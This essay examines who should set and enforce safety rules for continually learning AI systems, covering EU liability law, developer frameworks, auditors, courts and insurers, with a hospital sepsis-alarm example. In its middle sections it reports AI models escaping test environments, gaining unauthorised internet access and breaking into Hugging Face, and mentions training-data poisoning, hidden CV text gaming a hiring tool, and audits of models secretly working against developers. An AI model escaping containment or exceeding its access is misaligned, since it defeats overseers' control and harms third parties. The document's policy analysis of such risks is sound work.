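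Suppose a household robot learns from its owner's praise to move faster and then knocks over a visitor. Under the old rules, the manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory, but that defence now fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control.

The manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product, although member states may restrict this defence. Showing that it failed to imagine an event is not enough, and after the published work on reward hacking and forgetting, few developers could plausibly claim that these problems were unknown.

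If someone poisons the robot's training data and a defect in the robot allows the attack, the manufacturer's liability to the visitor stays the same. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. This gives companies a reason to keep the update logs that investigators need.

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so someone whose card is blocked by a fraud filter, or who is unfairly rejected by a hiring tool, would have to rely on other laws.

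In his Mint column, Matthan divides liability quite differently. He compares a model's developer to an electricity company, whose responsibility ends at the customer's meter. He argues that once the developer has built safeguards that can survive continual learning, the organisation using the model should be strictly liable for whatever the model learns there, even if the organisation took precautions. His example is a law firm whose model becomes expert at finding loopholes that criminals could exploit.

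This makes sense where the customer chooses the data and controls the updates. The EU Directive has a partly similar effect, because a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The comparison with electricity works less well for a hosted assistant, because the developer may hold the weights, set the reward and decide when to update, while an electricity company doesn't keep changing the wiring in a customer's house. A customer who can't inspect or stop the updates has little power to prevent the harm, so holding the customer strictly liable would give the developer too weak a reason to be careful.

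### One update, several answers

Complying with one set of rules may not help with another. A pre-determined change that needs no new assessment under the AI Act can still make a product defective under the liability rules. The Directive's recitals also treat a product that is substantially modified through continual learning as newly released on the day of the modification. A product sold before December 2026 could therefore come under the new liability rules because of something it learned later.

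Security updates can cause a sharper conflict between legal duties. Suppose applicants discover that invisible text in a CV raises their ranking in a hiring tool, and the provider retrains the tool to ignore it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, requires manufacturers to fix such weaknesses without delay. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as CERRE describes it, an update counts as routine if it brings no new or increased security risk. But if the retraining also changes how the tool ranks older applicants, it may be a substantial modification under the AI Act. The provider would then have to either leave the weakness open during a new assessment or release an unassessed system. It could avoid this choice if its original plan covered urgent security retraining and limited how much that retraining could change rankings between groups.

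In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses several AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first company recalibrates its system on newer data, as its approved plan allows. If the system used to class 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now classes 150, the other 50 get a less sensitive alarm, although nobody has changed the alarm system or tested it with the new scores. Neither company has made a substantial modification. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but the first company may not know which alarm system the hospital uses, and the second may not know that the scores have changed.

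## Who should set the security requirements

In CERRE's hospital example, both companies followed the rules and 50 patients still ended up with a less sensitive alarm. Better rules could prevent this, but people disagree about whether developers, hospitals, regulators or courts should write them. The question is hard to answer partly because it combines four jobs:

- deciding how much risk is acceptable;
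- turning that decision into technical tests;
- checking whether systems pass the tests;
- paying when something goes wrong.

Setting the requirements means choosing between values. Suppose a hospital can set its sepsis alarm to miss one patient a month and raise 300 false alarms, or to miss three and raise 100. A statistician can measure both settings but can't prove that finding two more patients is worth 200 more false alarms. Patients and staff bear the consequences, so they should have a say. Writing the tests takes technical knowledge, checking the system takes independence and access, and whoever pays for harm needs money and some control over its cause.

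In the United States, several bodies share responsibility for car safety. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a government agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, the agency checks some of them, and insurers and courts deal with the cost of accidents. Developers of general AI models mostly test their own models, publish the results and set the standards themselves.

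### Developers' own frameworks

Developers know their systems best, and often only they can act within hours. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes protection through training, closed test environments, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays OpenAI's account that in September a model in training used a flaw in the company's network settings to get limited internet access, and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI now has a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which is faster than any outside regulator could react.

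But OpenAI also judges its own work. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. Critics who want outside rules also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

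A company can also change its own rules. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rulebook, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

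Competition explains why such promises weaken. If one of three equally advanced companies pauses for three months, it falls behind, and the public still faces most of the risk because the other two continue. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but a better one for a rule that binds all three. OpenAI itself wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

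Developers can reply that outsiders would struggle to write good rules because the science is young. OpenAI is working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard. This difficulty is a good reason to involve developers in designing tests, but it also makes a developer's confidence in its own system weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

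The risks a company chooses to limit may also differ from those the law covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements, notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains, each company agrees to four layers of control:

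1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent board committee that receives reports from both.

The first layer covers deployment as well as training, so it could apply to a model that learns from its users. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common auditor or test method. One company could test every update while another tested one version a year, and both could claim to comply.

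The accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. ABC News reported that by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

The accord's supporters can point out that its signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a starting point. The accord has already had some effect, since OpenAI gives it as one reason for letting outside evaluators into its laboratories. However, companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, and the accord does not settle who pays for failure.

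### Standards bodies

Standards committees bring together researchers, officials and engineers from many companies. A shared test lets a hospital compare products and stops developers from choosing the tests their own models pass most easily.

Europe's record of leaving AI requirements to standards bodies is discouraging. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which contributed to the Act's postponement. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Bias baked in* (2025), found that 55% of the 143 committee members it examined worked for companies or consultancies. A committee like this can end up making a political choice in what looks like a technical document, such as how large a gap in error rates between men and women is tolerable.

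Industry members of a standards committee can fairly argue that they employ many of the people who understand these systems, and that a standard nobody can apply is useless. Lawmakers can use that expertise and still make the political choice themselves if they set the tolerated error rate and ask the committee only how to measure it. Delays in writing a standard also matter less if it avoids details that date quickly. For example, a requirement to compare every new version with a fixed, thoroughly tested one would still make sense after several generations of models.

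Britain is trying a faster approach. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the UK's AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. One institute can write a draft faster than a large committee, but other countries and companies will not be obliged to adopt it.

### One regulator per sector, or one for all AI

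Sector regulators know the consequences of errors in their sectors. A health regulator understands why a missed case of sepsis is worse than an unnecessary blood test, and why nurses start to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. But a general-purpose model is used in many sectors, and each regulator sees only some of its failures.

Suppose ten regulators each normally receive two complaints a week about AI advice, and a faulty update to a popular assistant doubles this to four. If complaints arrive independently, a given regulator would receive four or more in about one ordinary week out of seven, so none of the ten has much reason to investigate. But together they receive 40 complaints instead of 20, and chance alone would produce a total that high in only about one week in 19,000.

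A general AI regulator could spot this pattern and deal with the model's developer directly. It could also look for failures that spread from one sector to another. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, warn of cascading failures when AI agents operate in interdependent systems such as financial markets.

A general regulator could collect incident reports and test the underlying models, then pass the results to the sector regulators, who would decide how much risk to accept. This would address the main objection to a general regulator, which is that it wouldn't know enough about hospitals, banks or roads to set sensible limits for each.

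Neither Britain nor the United States has such a regulator. The closest bodies are national testing centres, and both depend on cooperation from others. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Access can also depend on a foreign government. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that the White House blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and later lifted the ban.

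The institute's standing in Britain has risen since then. The government announced an extra £120 million for it in October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's help to companies that want independent evaluations. But participation is still voluntary, so a company that dislikes the institute's findings could refuse it access next time.

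The American centre is in a weaker position. The government recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News reported that the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to softened or suppressed findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring more money and attention.

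In June, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That could make the centre harder to abolish, but wouldn't by itself protect its findings from political pressure. Results that the centre doesn't share also can't help a hospital choose a system.

New York has started its own testing programme, with more than 80 scientists. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," Governor Kathy Hochul said. But according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. It would therefore have trouble following a system that changed between disclosures.

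### Who chooses the auditor?

Independent auditors could combine technical skill with some distance from the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the task, the evaluators may see source code, training data and saved versions of models, which is far more access than testers of a finished product normally get.

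OpenAI still made the agreements with them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that companies select. An assessor who wants another contract has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. The Federation proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and provide funding.

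A field experiment on pollution supports this idea. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI systems are harder to audit because there is no agreed measurement to check, but evaluators chosen and paid by the developer have the same conflict of interest.

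OpenAI supports two Californian bills, SB 813, which it says covers the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, which it says sets standards for AI auditors. As first introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers a defence against some claims for harm. That combination is risky because the legal defence gives developers a reason to seek out the most lenient certifier. The state could withdraw approval from lenient certifiers, but it would first have to identify them.

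Illinois's SB 315 relies on yearly independent audits. Suppose a system changes every day and has a serious fault for ten days in a row during the year. An auditor who tests one version, chosen at random, has less than a 3% chance of picking a faulty one. If the company saves all 365 versions, the auditor can test every tenth version, 36 in total, and will include at least one with the fault. The tests still have to detect the fault, and the company must not be able to alter the saved copies.

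An auditor can also test the update gate by submitting deliberately damaged updates. If the gate blocks 59 out of 59, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of faults of that kind. A regulator learns more about next month's updates from this test than from a test of today's model. A yearly audit is therefore useful if it examines the saved versions and the gate, but it can't replace daily monitoring.

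### Operators and customers

A hospital, bank or school that operates a learning system decides where to use it and often what it learns from. Its staff know when local conditions change, such as when a hospital gets a new scanner or closes a ward, and they may notice strange behaviour before the developer does. This is a good reason to let operators stop the system from learning, exclude unreliable data and set stricter limits than the regulator requires.

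Customers usually can't inspect the model they use. Rescorla points out that the most capable models are all closed and that anyone who uses a hosted model has to trust its provider. A large hospital group might negotiate the right to refuse an update, return to an earlier version and see the update log, but a small clinic would probably have to accept the standard contract. Regulators could solve this by requiring providers to give every customer at least these rights in sectors where errors can seriously harm people.

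### Courts

Courts can make a company pay for harm that no rule covered, so they don't need to predict every way a system might fail. The prospect of paying gives the company a reason to take care. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $10 million and reduce the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point, preventing $50 million of harm on average. A developer that expects to pay for all of the harm has a strong reason to wait. If it expects to pay for only a tenth, waiting saves it $5 million on average, which is less than the delay costs, so it has a financial reason to release the system without waiting.

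California is now testing this approach. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he argues that the company's testing is a public nuisance and breaks the state's law on unfair competition. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbots.

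IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI had told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of this size. The court could count violations differently, and the state's other demands, that OpenAI give up profits and change its practices, could matter far more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

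The case also shows how slowly courts work. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a ruling could take years. If he wins an order to change OpenAI's practices, a judge will have to decide which safeguards are good enough, probably with help from the same kinds of experts who advise regulators.

A legal claim over harm caused by a system that keeps learning would be harder to prove, because the injured person might have to trace the fault to a particular update or source of data. Courts can set damages that reflect the harm only if a rule had already required the company to keep update logs and saved versions of the system.

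### Insurers

Insurers can act before an accident by charging careless customers more. They normally inspect a risk at the start of a policy, set a price from past claims and look again at renewal. This approach fails for AI systems that change after the policy begins and have little history of claims, as a law firm's article on Mondaq explains.

Suppose the chance of a £2 million claim is 0.1% in the first month and grows by 20% a month as the system drifts. An insurer who assumed the risk would stay at its first-month level would expect £24,000 in claims over the year, but the true expected cost is about £79,000.

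The article suggests that insurers may want to see error rates, drift, occasions when people overrode the system, and evidence that the operator can roll back an update. A customer without monitoring might get less cover or none. The insurer also has to judge whether the monitoring is effective, because a dashboard that nobody reads doesn't reduce the risk. Disputes will arise when logs have gaps or a customer ignored a warning.

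Losses are also harder to insure when many hospitals share a model. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a £2 million claim in a year, the insurer expects ten claims. If the claims are independent, it will rarely see more than 20. If all the hospitals use the same model and fail together, the insurer has no claims in most years and then £2 billion of claims at once. Insurers are likely to exclude or cap this kind of loss. Hospitals and patients would then lack full protection in the rare event when they most need it, unless the government agreed to cover the rest.

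### A hospital that learns from its own patients

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis alarm that updates itself every week from the hospital's own records, and four of its patients develop sepsis in a typical week. A reasonable division of the work would be:

| | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated error rate | The health regulator sets the maximum, and the hospital can choose a stricter limit | The hospital, through the alarm's settings | The health regulator |
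| Update gate | A standards body writes the method, and the health regulator approves it | The developer | An auditor whom the developer doesn't choose |
| Rollback | The law creates the duty, and the health regulator approves the trigger | The hospital for its own copy, the developer for faults shared by many hospitals | The health regulator |

The regulator should set limits for both missed cases and false alarms, after consulting patients and clinicians. The developer shouldn't set them, because it earns money from looser limits. The hospital shouldn't set them alone either, because a hospital that is short of nurses might accept more missed cases to get fewer alarms.

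The tolerated rate of missed cases also determines how often the hospital can safely update the system. If the limit is 10%, a new version has to detect 29 cases in a row to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. At four cases a week, collecting 29 new ones takes about seven weeks, so the hospital can't properly test a weekly update on its own patients. Even a version that misses only 5% of cases has just a 23% chance of detecting all 29, and a test that allowed a few misses would need more cases. A 2% limit would require 149 detections in a row, which would take about 37 weeks.

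The developer could test each version on cases from many hospitals, but this wouldn't show whether the alarm had learned something wrong from this hospital's patients. A sensible compromise is to let the alarm learn weekly in the background but put a new version into use only every few months. The hospital should also keep some test cases that the developer never sees.

The hospital needs a rollback trigger that staff can apply without a meeting, such as two or more missed cases in a week. If the alarm misses exactly 10% of cases, this will happen by chance about three times a year. If the miss rate has risen to 30%, the trigger will take about three weeks on average to go off, and about three patients will have been missed by then. Waiting for three misses in one week would cut false triggers to about one every five years, but a bad version would then run for about 12 weeks and miss around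 14 patients. A false trigger loses only some recent learning, so the two-miss trigger is better. Both delays would be longer if doctors took weeks to confirm who had sepsis.

The hospital must be able to roll back the system without the developer's permission. A rule that made hospitals wait for the developer would have prolonged the University of Michigan's problem with sepsis alerts in 2020. The developer should have to warn other hospitals when the same fault could affect them.

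In Mint, Matthan proposes making the hospital strictly liable for anything the system learned in use. He warns that a model trained in a hospital could become extremely good at identifying treatments that kill without detection. The hospital can reduce that danger by controlling who uses the model, so it makes sense for it to bear some liability. But the developer controls the learning rule, so it would be fairer to let an injured patient claim the full amount from either of them. The hospital and developer could then use the logs to divide the cost, and the patient wouldn't have to work out which update caused the harm.

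When so many bodies share the work, each may assume that another is checking. The developer might rely on the auditor, who checks once a year, while the hospital relies on the developer. The regulator should therefore require a named person at the hospital to approve each new version and to answer for any delay in rolling it back. A small hospital with one sepsis case a week would need more than six months to collect 29 cases, so it would be better off with a frozen model that the developer updates and tests centrally.
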